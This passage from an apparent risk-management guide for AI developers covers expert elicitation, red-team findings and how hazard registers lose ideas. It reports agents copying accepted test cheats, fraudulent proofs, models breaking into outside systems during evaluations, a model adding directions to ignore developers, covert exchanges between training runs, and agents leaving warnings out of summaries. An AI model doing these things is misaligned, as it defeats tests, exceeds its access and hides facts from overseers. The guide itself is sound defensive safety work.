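The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. With new safeguards, five still exceeded 10%: three of those in the table, plus environmental harm and inequality. The experts thought governments and developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public were most exposed.

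The probabilities warrant some caution. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who specialise in a danger may also be unusually worried about it. Nobody scored the experts on calibration questions. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

The comments also suggest that experts read the scale differently. One wrote that AI scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The scale has no such threshold, so the expert had apparently spread the $100 billion over five years. On that reading, ordinary fraud adds up to a catastrophe. Another expert could have pictured a single $100 billion event, and the average would combine both readings.

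The greatest limitation for a developer looking for unprecedented hazards is that the experts worked from a fixed list of 24 risks. The list came from an existing classification of 1,725 documented risks from 74 frameworks, and the published methods describe no way for an expert to add to it. All the experts also chose their top three concerns from this list.

The study aimed to rank risks, and a fixed list is reasonable for that, but it cannot reveal a hazard that the list leaves out. One of the 24 categories, "multi-agent risks", would include the coding agents that leave one another tips on skipping security scans. A high score for that category would give the developer reason to worry about groups of agents, but would not lead the developer to the wiki.

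Some experts put new ideas in their comments anyway. Under "loss of consensus reality", one warned that most websites cannot tell an AI agent on someone's phone from the phone's owner, with consequences for banking and elections. A hazard search could have made this a separate candidate with its own estimate, but here it remained a comment on a broader category. The fixed format also distorted the answers on the welfare of AI systems. The harm scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the environment, and Saeri and colleagues left the welfare ratings out of their main charts because experts struggled to interpret the question.

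### Opening the first round

The simplest remedy is to ask for hazards before asking for numbers. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* combined this with IDEA, so the participants themselves submitted the issues that they later scored. A developer could do the same in four steps:

1. Each expert privately writes down three hazards, each with a route to harm, before seeing any list.
2. The organiser merges duplicates, keeps the original wording on file, and adds relevant hazards from the existing register.
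3. The experts estimate the likelihood and severity of each hazard, and can still add one that they think is missing.
4. They discuss the hazards on which they differ most, and estimate again.

With twelve experts, this gives up to 36 hazards instead of a list that the organiser chose. It also takes longer. The organiser gains some power over the result, because merging "agents buy approvals" into "fraud" removes the new idea just as deleting it would. The person who submitted a hazard should therefore approve any merger. Hazards added in step 3 will have had less scrutiny than the others, so the organiser should give them an extra round.

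In an open round, experts start without a prepared list, so they can name something the organiser has never heard of. Like a horizon scan, though, an open round doesn't guarantee new ideas.

### When no question has a known answer

Cooke's model works best when the calibration questions closely resemble the real ones. An expert on food poisoning can answer questions about last year's salmonella tests, but a hazard that has never occurred has no past results to ask about. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) records doubts about whether expert elicitation suits such technical and novel subjects, and notes that few people understand both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur.

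A developer can still test its experts on parts of the problem. For "Two keys, one brain", it could ask:

| Question | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|
| In how many of last quarter's 2,000 copy requests did both approvals arrive within ten seconds? | Now: the answer is in company logs that the panel hasn't seen |
| Of 500 suspicious requests that testers will send next month, how many will agents approve? | In six weeks |
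| How many teams will have given an agent access to an approval account by December? | In six months |

The first row uses measurements that somebody has already made but not published, as Cooke and colleagues recommend. AI developers have plenty of these. Anyone who helps write the questions has to stay off the panel. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of an oyster parasite, applied this rule to the two specialists who had helped with its 15 calibration questions. Its panel also began by discussing whether the questions were fair, which makes it harder for an expert with a poor score to complain afterwards.

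The other two rows rely on questions that resolve soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes holding frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording how well each kind of forecaster does. Between 2021 and 2023, for example, AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

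According to the same report, it is an open problem whether skill at these questions carries over to rare or distant events. The best-known attempt to compare the two kinds of forecasting is a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The groups' similar short-term records are no help in deciding which to believe about catastrophe.

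Another drawback of near-term questions about AI is that their answers tend to depend on one another. If the next model is much more capable than anyone expected, an expert could be wrong on eight questions for a single reason. Cooke's accuracy score counts those as eight separate mistakes, and the 2026 simulation confirmed that this penalises experts too heavily. The analyst should mix questions about models with questions about other subjects, such as staff behaviour and customers.

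Some companies may decide to ask language models instead of experts. Models are cheap, don't tire during long questionnaires, and can forecast well. The system in *AIA Forecaster* was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in 2025. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* were keen to find out whether simulated experts could replace scarce human ones, but some worried about the lack of evidence. For models as for people, a good record on ordinary forecasts doesn't show an ability to judge unprecedented hazards. Simulated experts that run on the same model may also share its blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

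If a company can't write good calibration questions, it should weight its experts equally and publish the full range of their estimates. Near-term questions are still worth asking, even if nobody trusts them enough to set weights, because they can show experts that they are overconfident before they estimate the chance of a disaster. An expert whose 90% ranges miss seven answers out of ten, for example, learns that those ranges are much too narrow.

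### What to keep from each round

The essential record is a table with each expert's estimates in every round and the reasons they gave at the time. It can leave out names, but each expert needs the same code in every round, or nobody can tell who changed their mind. In the reef study, participants chose their own code names.

The company should also keep the exact wording of the questions and everything the experts saw between rounds. If the organiser's summary left out the reason for the 40%, an auditor will find the omission by comparing the summary with the original comments. For calibration questions, the company should keep the answers, the date each became known, and the resulting weights.

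The organiser should write down the rule for combining estimates before any arrive. Otherwise someone could get 2% from one rule and 9.6% from another, then choose the more convenient figure. Rules can also be unclear by accident. Saeri and colleagues define consensus partly by the share of experts who chose the median rating, but their paper gives the minimum share as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another.

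Changes between rounds are the most informative part of the file. When B moves from 2% to 15% and writes "didn't know about the ten-minute rule", B clearly learned something from the discussion. If everyone moves to the median in round 2 and nobody gives a reason, they may have been deferring to the group, and notes from a peer reviewer who observed the discussion would help an auditor decide. It is harder to interpret a panel where no number changes. In the 272-expert study, the later questionnaires already contained each person's earlier answers. This saves time, but an expert who left an answer unchanged could have reconsidered it or just clicked "next". Asking experts to confirm each estimate they keep, and to say briefly why the other side's reasons didn't persuade them, would let an auditor tell the difference.

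## Using red-team findings to discover new hazards

Red teamers run a model and deliberately try to make it misbehave, so they can observe behavior that a panel of experts could only estimate. Sometimes they see something that nobody had thought of. That observation becomes useful for a risk register once someone has worked out what harm it could lead to.

### Listed and open-ended testing

In list-based testing, the developer decides beforehand which harms to look for and how to score them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets out to identify "unprecedented risks" but assesses models on five fixed subjects: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for four kinds of harm. Such lists let a developer compare one model with the next and decide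 in advance what result would stop a launch.

In open-ended testing, the testers get a working system and no list of hazards to look for. They note whatever surprises them, change one thing and try again. The results are hard to compare, and two good teams may find quite different things.

A good result on a test for a listed harm means that the testers didn't get that harm out of the model under those conditions. It isn't good evidence about other harms, because the list isn't a random sample of everything that could go wrong. Developers list the harms they already understand, then train their models and build their safeguards with those harms in mind.

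Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", and its threat model for misaligned AI has eight specific pathways to catastrophe. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that ruling out eight dangers is good evidence about a ninth only if the developer hadn't prepared for those eight in particular. The list may also be short because the search for dangers was not systematic. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

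Tests for listed hazards can also produce evidence of unlisted ones if somebody reads the transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company reviewed old test transcripts in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The company found three cases in which a Claude model had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. Nobody could tell from a score for hacking skill whose computer the model broke into. A developer could have someone reread a random sample of transcripts every month, looking only for things nobody was testing for.

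### Who tests, and who classifies the result

A developer's own staff know the system and can reach its internal tools, but they share its builders' assumptions. Outsiders are more likely to question those assumptions, but they often have access only to a chat window. A red team testing coding agents needs access to the system as the company will run it, including multiple agents, the shared wiki, the code repository and the automated checks.

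Testers also need time that isn't assigned to specific harms. Suppose a tester has five days to check five harms. While checking whether an agent will write malware, she notices that it reads other agents' rejected work before it starts. This has nothing to do with malware, and finding out whether it matters would take two days. She needs those days to finish her checklist, so she will probably write one line about it or nothing. Leaving perhaps a third of her hours unassigned would let her follow it up.

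Someone then has to decide whether a finding is a new kind of hazard or another instance of a known one. That person shouldn't run the affected product, because a new hazard means extra work for the product's owner and perhaps a delay. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure that a developer could adapt. Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour, and the safety and alignment teams review it. Employees who think the company should disclose a case but are overruled can go to senior leadership. OpenAI designed this procedure to decide what to publish, but the same people could decide what belongs in the register.

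Classifying findings is difficult. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's three incidents, and another that the UK AI Security Institute reported, to poor operational security and two alignment issues. The alignment issues were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards (the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and tests) had described both.

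Even if a red-team finding shows a familiar tendency in the models, as it may well do, it can reveal a new hazard, because a hazard includes the route to harm. An entry for "harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" would cover both an agent that hacks a stranger's server and an agent that pays a stranger to approve a drug order, but the two need different safeguards and different owners. A practical test is whether the safeguards in the existing entry would have stopped the new case. If not, the finding needs its own entry or a substantial change to the old one.

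### The route from finding to register

1. **Reproduce the behaviour.** Someone other than the finder runs the test again, several times, and records how often the behaviour appears. If it never reappears, the finding stays on file as a candidate hazard with that fact noted, because a rare behaviour can still matter across a million uses.
2. **State the mechanism without the specific prompt.** A finding tied to one prompt invites the developer to block that prompt and move on. A general statement is also safer to circulate, because it doesn't tell readers how to repeat an attack.
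3. **Ask what harm it could cause at greater scale or capability.** The answer should say who gets hurt and how.
4. **Search the register for a match.** The search should cover mechanisms and safeguards as well as words.
5. **Propose an entry or a change.** If the decider refuses, the finding goes into the rejection log with the reason.

Few developers publicly promise to use red-team findings to look for new hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks at 10% or below on feeding red-team findings into risk models.

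### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides a good finding to use in searching for new hazards. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments rather than open-ended red teaming, but a red team with access to several agents could have come across the same behaviour.

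Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised them, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore stop and explain, or submit correct code and fail. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

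The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked in, and six frontier models. Most used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which produced these results:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| Accepted cheat, followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
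| Cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In the same networks, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Someone who tested this model alone would have seen a fairly low rate of cheating and had no reason to expect 94%.

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, and two smaller open models, cheated more often when the record contained an accepted cheat. For gpt-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%. The rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A developer therefore has to repeat the experiment with its own model and tools.

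Google DeepMind researchers saw something similar among 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak reports that the group "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes this way. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

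Without the faulty test and the model's name, the finding describes a general mechanism in which an agent that sees a colleague's rule-breaking work tends to break the rule too, especially if an automated check has accepted the work.

Vaid considers two explanations, that the label acts as permission and that the record simply supplies a method that works. Some evidence favours permission. Among single agents with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. However, most agents copied a planted cheat even when the record labelled it rejected, which suggests that the method matters too.

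The two explanations call for different safeguards. If permission drives the copying, the developer should be careful about what its systems mark as accepted. If the method drives it, the developer should remove cheats from the record, although Vaid leaves testing this to future research. The single-agent result also shows that solo testing could have caught part of the problem, though not the spread, if a tester had thought to include that one sentence.

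Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents said nothing, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

Suppose the developer's coding agents maintain the software that orders stock for pharmacies and can read one another's accepted code. A test of the dose limits breaks. One agent writes code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, the automated check accepts it, and other agents copy the trick. Later a dose limit itself fails, nobody notices, and patients take tablets ten times too strong.

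The last part of this story goes beyond the evidence. Every problem in the study had a test that no honest solution could pass, so the results don't show that agents would cheat on a sound test. The evidence on whether cheating persists is mixed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The 94% figure therefore shouldn't be entered in the likelihood field.

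More capable agents might find the first cheat more often, or write it so that a reviewer misses it. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is reassuring about current reviewers. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

**Searching the register.** The developer already has an entry about coding agents that leave tips in shared files and lead later agents to skip security scans. Its safeguards block agents from editing build instructions and count skipped scans, so they would miss an agent that copies accepted code without doing either. A hurried reader would still match the new finding to this entry, because in both cases agents pick up a bad practice from a shared store.

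The finding should have its own entry, linked to the old one: "Coding agents copy a colleague's accepted trick for passing a test, and faulty code reaches customers." Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting honest agents' warnings to the team before the work is marked as accepted. The timing matters because, after a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

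The entry should also record what remains uncertain. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. For real systems, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that used exploits suggested by other agents, but says that agents probably wouldn't have found the message board involved unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. It is therefore unclear how strongly the behaviour spreads outside experiments among agents that weren't looking for a shortcut.

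### Have developers named new categories?

No published case from 2026 appears to show open-ended testing leading a developer to name a new risk category, though several come close.

Anthropic is the most informative example because it publishes the most detail. In February, according to the news site SOFX, its threat model listed eight pathways by which a model could cause a catastrophe through sabotage, including poisoning training data and copying itself to outside servers. By August, Anthropic's models had broken into real systems, and the company had changed the threat model's heading from "Sabotage" to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" but kept the same eight pathways. Mowshowitz objects that the threat model concentrates on intentional harm, whereas much of what went wrong at OpenAI was a side effect of models pursuing other goals.

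In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and gives the incident disclosures as the reason. The incidents changed the rating of a risk the company had already listed.

Researchers at the company also named a new behaviour, "answer thrashing", in which a model settles on one answer during training and then gives another after seemingly confused loops of reasoning. The name describes a behaviour but not how it could cause harm, so answer thrashing isn't yet a hazard.

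OpenAI's six disclosures in September contain good raw material for discovering new hazards. In one, an unreleased model kept summaries of its earlier work and added directions to ignore developer messages. In another, models used an internal software repository to exchange requests and answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate. Fried and Sabin report them as incidents and mention no new category of hazard.

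Companies may have made discoveries that they haven't published. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not acknowledge that its agents had written to outside websites until researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Broad categories could also explain the absence of published discoveries. Almost any surprising behaviour by an agent fits under "loss of control", so a company that classifies findings at that level may never need a new heading. Auditors should look at the individual hazard statements under each heading.

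Public summaries don't help auditors much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". That sentence could come from a thorough open-ended search that found nothing or from a set of listed tests. The auditor has to ask which tests were open-ended, how long they ran, and what the testers wrote down.

### How findings get lost

Fixing the bug that exposed a hazard can hide the hazard. In Vaid's experiments, the bug was a faulty test. Repairing it would remove the agents' reason to cheat, and an engineer could then reasonably close the ticket, but the agents would remain just as ready to copy one another. Anthropic's models likewise reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment.

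Fried and Sabin report that many security experts argue basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. They may be right, and the developer should install the controls. But Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blames both weak controls and models that improved faster than expected. Anyone closing a red-team ticket should therefore first have to fill in one more field: "Once we fix this, could the same behaviour cause harm in another way?" An auditor can read twenty closed tickets and try to answer that question for each.

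A red-team contract can prevent a discovery before testing starts by fixing the list of harms and paying only for work on that list. Few of these contracts are public, so it's hard to know how common this is. The nearest public evidence comes from a document review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the company's internal report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers expect the terms to be different in future.

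Reviewers working on those terms can find flaws in the company's argument, but they can't discover a behaviour that the company hasn't written down. A contract for finding new hazards should give testers access to the system and let them spend part of their time looking for harms that aren't on the list, at the same rate of pay. It should also require them to report anything serious they notice outside the scope. If every finding from two years of outside testing falls under a listed harm, the auditor should ask the testers what they left out.

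Results can also arrive after the release decision. Companies that follow the EU Code must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market and run lighter tests at set points during development, but publication may come later. Anthropic announced that its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 would appear shortly after the model's launch. The company had already prepared the report, so its decision-makers could have used it, but the public couldn't respond to it before the launch.

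Some findings will always be late, because outsiders such as Vaid usually study models that are already on sale. The developer needs someone with the authority to restrict a released model, and a rule that late findings go through the same five steps. For the company's own red team, the auditor can compare the dates when testing began, when the finding reached the register's owner, and when executives approved the release. If testing began two days before approval, the auditor should find out who chose the date and whether the red team had asked for longer.

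## Turning session output into register entries

After a session, somebody has to turn handwritten sheets, chains of events and test notes into register entries. Most ideas disappear at this stage. Many should, because they duplicate each other or hazards already in the register. But an idea can also disappear because two people each thought the other had typed it up, and a year later nobody can tell whether it was left out on purpose.

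### An invented example: 120 statements, six new entries

In this fictional example, the developer's register has 50 entries at the start of May. Over the next three weeks, staff hold three sessions: the pre-mortem of 14 May, a meeting about signals from a horizon scan, and the pharmacy workshop.

| What the sessions produced | Number |
|---|---|
| Raw statements | 120 |
| Distinct statements after merging duplicates | 70 |
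| Of the 70: already in the register | 40 |
| Of the 70: new candidates | 30 |

| What happened to the 30 new candidates | Number |
|---|---|
| Became new entries | 6 |
| Changed existing entries | 4 |
| Rejected, with reasons | 12 |
| No record | 8 |

Six entries from 120 statements would be a good result for three sessions, though the number may look small. Fifty of the statements were duplicates and 40 more were already familiar. Of the remaining 30, a third changed the register in some way.

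The eight ideas without a record are the problem, because it is unclear whether someone rejected them for good reasons or overlooked them. One of them is "Summaries got rosier", the idea that agents could learn to leave warnings out of test summaries. Only one person at the pre-mortem had written it down, so nobody else noticed when it went missing.

### Five records to set up beforehand

The developer can count the missing eight only because it had prepared some records before the first session.

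| Record | What it contains | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Dated copy of the register | All 50 entries as they stood before the sessions | Checking that the 40 "known" hazards really were there, and seeing which entries changed |
| Written rule for admitting a hazard | The tests that a candidate has to pass | Judging a hazard in the company's most profitable product by the same standard as any other |
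| Identifier for every candidate | A number for each raw statement, which it keeps after a merger | Noticing that a candidate has gone missing |
| Origin field in each entry | The session and the identifiers behind the entry | Finding the words that somebody originally wrote |
| Rejection log | Each rejected candidate, with the reason, date and decider | Telling a decision from an accident, and reopening the case if the reason no longer holds |

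The copy of the register is the simplest form of the version history that Ziosi and colleagues recommend. It has to be made before the sessions, since a later copy could include an entry that somebody added after hearing the idea in a session. The facilitator should number the statements before anyone leaves. "They teach each other bad habits" was number 9 at the pre-mortem, so the finished entry on skipped security scans can list "candidate 9" as its origin.

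The admission rule can be short. The developer might admit a candidate if it has a believable route to serious harm, the safeguards in existing entries would not stop it, and somebody could act on it or watch for it within a year. The rule shouldn't require a past incident or a minimum likelihood, because unprecedented hazards would fail both tests.

OpenAI has published a rule for the similar decision of which dangerous capabilities to track. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that a capability has to meet all five criteria. Anyone can check a decision against such a list, but "measurable" would be a bad test for admission to a register because it would exclude every hazard that nobody yet knows how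 to measure.

### Merging and comparing

Two statements are duplicates only if they describe the same route to harm. The pharmacy workshop produced one hazard about agents buying approvals and another about careless checks at the counter. Both end with a patient taking the wrong drug, but merging them into "patients receive incorrect medication" would hide that they need different controls. A login that only the pharmacist has could help stop agents from buying approvals, for example, but would do nothing about careless checks.

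Rewording can do the same damage without any merger. Here is what could have happened to the workshop's best idea:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Training on fast results teaches agents to get round slow safety checks, and people come to harm wherever those checks protected them | Poor-quality training data makes models less reliable |
| Match in the register | None | "Training data quality" |
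| Safeguard | Exclude any order whose approval nobody has verified | Remove errors and duplicates from the data |
| Result | New entry | Marked as known |

Each edit would have seemed reasonable. One person shortens the sentence to fit a spreadsheet cell, and another replaces its odd phrases with the register's usual terms. By then the sentence does match an existing entry. But cleaning the data would leave the fast orders in, because they look like successes.

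In the example, the participant who had raised the idea saw the new wording and objected, and the idea became one of the six new entries. Without that objection, it would have been grouped with the 40 known hazards. Few people would look for a mistake there, because a high number of matches makes the register seem thorough. Whoever declares a match should therefore record which entry it matches and which of that entry's safeguards would stop the new case.

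Auditors do find changed wording in practice. In Contra Costa Health's July 2025 *Safety Audit Summary* for an oil refinery in Martinez, California, county inspectors reported "discrepancies" between original and final recommendations under incident investigations. The summary gives no details, and the changes may have been harmless, but the inspectors could not have found them if the refinery had kept only the final versions.

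### Writing the hazard statement

The 30 new candidates now need proper hazard statements. Safety engineers have a useful format for this in System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it to AI and tried it on three systems, including one that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. The format describes an unsafe action in five parts, which would work as follows for the pre-mortem line "Nobody reads tickets any more":

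- **Who or what acts:** the agent that tidies the ticket system
- **The action:** merging two tickets
- **How it goes wrong:** the agent merges tickets that it should have kept apart (in other cases, the trouble could be an action that comes too late or never comes)
- **The conditions:** an employee's report of dangerous model behaviour resembles a routine bug
- **The hazard it leads to:** the safety team doesn't see the report before the model's release

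The writer then adds who could get hurt. Filling in the parts often shows that the original line contained two hazards or none. It can also make an unusual idea look ordinary, so the writer should keep the original wording next to the new statement.

The statement should also list its assumptions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to document the assumptions behind each estimate, partly because unexpected AI behaviour may invalidate assumptions that nobody stated. For the ticket hazard, one assumption is that employees report dangerous behaviour only through tickets. If they also have a hotline, the hazard is much smaller, and somebody should reread the entry if the company later closes the hotline.

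### Who should decide

The head of risk, a safety researcher, and a manager from an unrelated product could meet as a panel and decide on all 30 in an afternoon. The owner of the affected product should attend and comment but not decide alone.

The owner wants to avoid extra work and delay. The owner has also usually approved the feature already, so admitting the hazard means accepting that the approval overlooked something. Even an honest owner will easily think of reasons why the harm couldn't happen.

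But the owner knows the product best. A panel of outsiders could admit a hazard that an existing setting already prevents, and an owner who had no say may not take responsibility for the entry. The owner should therefore see each candidate in advance and send the panel written comments. If the comments contain a fact that rules out the hazard, the panel can check it and reject the candidate.

California has a stricter version of this arrangement for oil refineries. Under a rule from the California Department of Industrial Relations, in effect since October 2017, a team analyses the hazards of a process and recommends changes. The employer makes the final decision, but it can reject a recommendation only by showing in writing that:

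- the analysis behind it contains material factual errors,
- it isn't relevant to process safety, or
- it is infeasible, for reasons other than cost alone.

The employer can also replace a recommended safeguard with another that is at least as effective. In either case it must invite the team's comments, keep any written ones, and document its final decision. Every accepted recommendation gets corrective actions, each with a completion date and a responsible person.

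An AI developer could copy most of this, particularly the step of telling people what became of the ideas they raised. Some of the grounds for rejection would need to change, because the California rule is about proposed remedies, which can reasonably be rejected as infeasible. If nobody knows how to prevent a serious harm, the company has even more reason to keep that hazard in the register.

### What goes in the rejection log

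Rejection logs have a legal precedent in the same state. Since amending its industrial safety ordinance in 2000, Contra Costa County, home to several refineries, has required plants to document the "evidence and reasons" for any hazard-analysis action they don't carry out (Contra Costa Health, 2024).

A good reason for rejecting a candidate could later turn out to be wrong. Suppose one of the developer's 12 rejected candidates was that the pharmacy agent could phone a pharmacist and pretend to be a doctor. The log might read: "Rejected 28 May by the panel. The agent has no access to a phone line. Reopen if it gets one." An engineer who adds a calling feature in October can find this entry by searching the log for "phone", which wouldn't work if the reason were only "out of scope" or "too speculative".

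Company lawyers may object that the log lists dangers the company knew about and ignored, and that it would look very bad in court after an accident. That risk is real, but even without a log, the raw sheets would show that somebody had raised the danger, and the company couldn't show that it had considered it.

The panel's chair can prevent most unexplained losses by checking, before the meeting ends, that the new entries, changes and rejections add up to the number of new candidates. In the example, they add up to 22 (6 + 4 + 12), but there were 30 candidates. The chair could have found the missing eight while everyone was still in the room.

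### The main register or a watch list

Some candidates have a believable route to serious harm, but nobody yet knows whether its first step is possible. A developer can add these to the main register or keep them on a separate watch list.

People act on the main register, which is the best argument for using it. Its entries have owners and deadlines, and executives read it before a launch. A watch list lacks owners, deadlines and executive readers unless somebody insists on them. It can also become a polite way to reject an idea without giving a reason.

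One reason to keep speculative hazards on a separate watch list is that they can draw attention away from urgent entries. Another is that in a register that ranks risks by likelihood, an unfounded "low" sends a speculative hazard to the bottom. If owners write "high" to avoid this, managers stop trusting the likelihood column.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts broad areas of capability into Tracked Categories, which meet the five criteria, and Research Categories, which could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. According to The Decoder, the Research Categories include autonomous replication and sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do during tests. OpenAI says it is investing in better threat models and testing techniques for these areas, but the established safeguards belong to the Tracked Categories.

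A watch list is probably worth having for a developer that gets 30 new candidates from three sessions, provided that each item has a named person, a sign to look for, and a date by which the panel must admit it, reject it, or renew it with a reason. The panel could also put a candidate on the list when its vote is split.

As the one exception, a hazard should go in the main register, however speculative it is, if it could cause severe harm and a precaution would take little effort. "Two keys, one brain", in which agents control both of the accounts that guard a model's weights, qualifies because somebody can check the access settings in an afternoon.

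The developer in the example had no watch list. If it had, some of the 12 rejected candidates would probably have gone on it. A watch list wouldn't have saved the eight, because nobody made a decision about them.

### Owners, and what "closed" means in the process industries

Once the panel admits a hazard to the register, the product's owner normally becomes responsible for the entry and its actions. Oil, gas and chemical companies have decades of experience with this stage, because their hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs) produce long lists of recommendations. None of the sources here gives an industry-wide completion rate for these recommendations, but they describe several ways the follow-up fails.

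The simplest failure is that nobody does the work. In Chemical Processing's *Foil HAZOP Failings* (2019), an engineer with more than thirty years of experience recalls a plant where staff hadn't touched 90% of the items on a chlorine checklist two years after the study. The engineer cut that share to 10% in three months, which suggests that the items weren't especially difficult.

Performance also varies widely between sites. Cheung (2021), a supervising engineer for Contra Costa County, presented figures for eight sites in 2019. One refinery had 148 overdue recommendations from hazard analyses, while the other seven sites had between 0 and 19 each. The figures don't show how many recommendations each site had in total, so a large refinery with thousands of recommendations may look worse than it was.

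Other companies record the work as done when it isn't. *The Importance of Monitoring NON-Tolerable Scenarios and Its Recommendations* (2024) describes a company that redid its studies after a major accident. At one facility, it reassessed about 6,000 scenarios in 18 months and produced more than 1,600 recommendations. The engineers, technicians and operators responsible for them could mark their own items as implemented without the plant managers' approval. Everyone assumed the risks were under control until an internal audit checked a sample and found that emails describing what should be done had been filed as evidence that it had been done.

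The company then rechecked all its worst scenarios, made the plant managers personally responsible for the new recommendations, and started monthly audits. Only a couple of those scenarios still depend on operators keeping watch. This supports giving the action to a manager with real authority over the product, as long as someone else checks the result.

Such checks used to be rare. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators in the 1990s for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. At most of them, the operating side or the project engineer closed the actions, and only a small minority had a second party or the safety department verify them. The practice may have improved since, but the Chemical Industries Association's *Why is it important to be HAZOP ready* still describes the typical follow-up record as "nearly always spreadsheet based and lacking evidence".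 It makes an exception for engineering contractors, whose clients pay them to write close-out reports.

The same survey is the closest match in this evidence to the eight missing candidates. Some operators recorded only the items that led to an action, so hazards that the team discussed and dismissed were not recorded. Others recorded every prompt, even those that revealed nothing. Rushton and colleagues concluded that incomplete records seriously undermine quality assurance, but warned that fuller records don't necessarily mean a better study.

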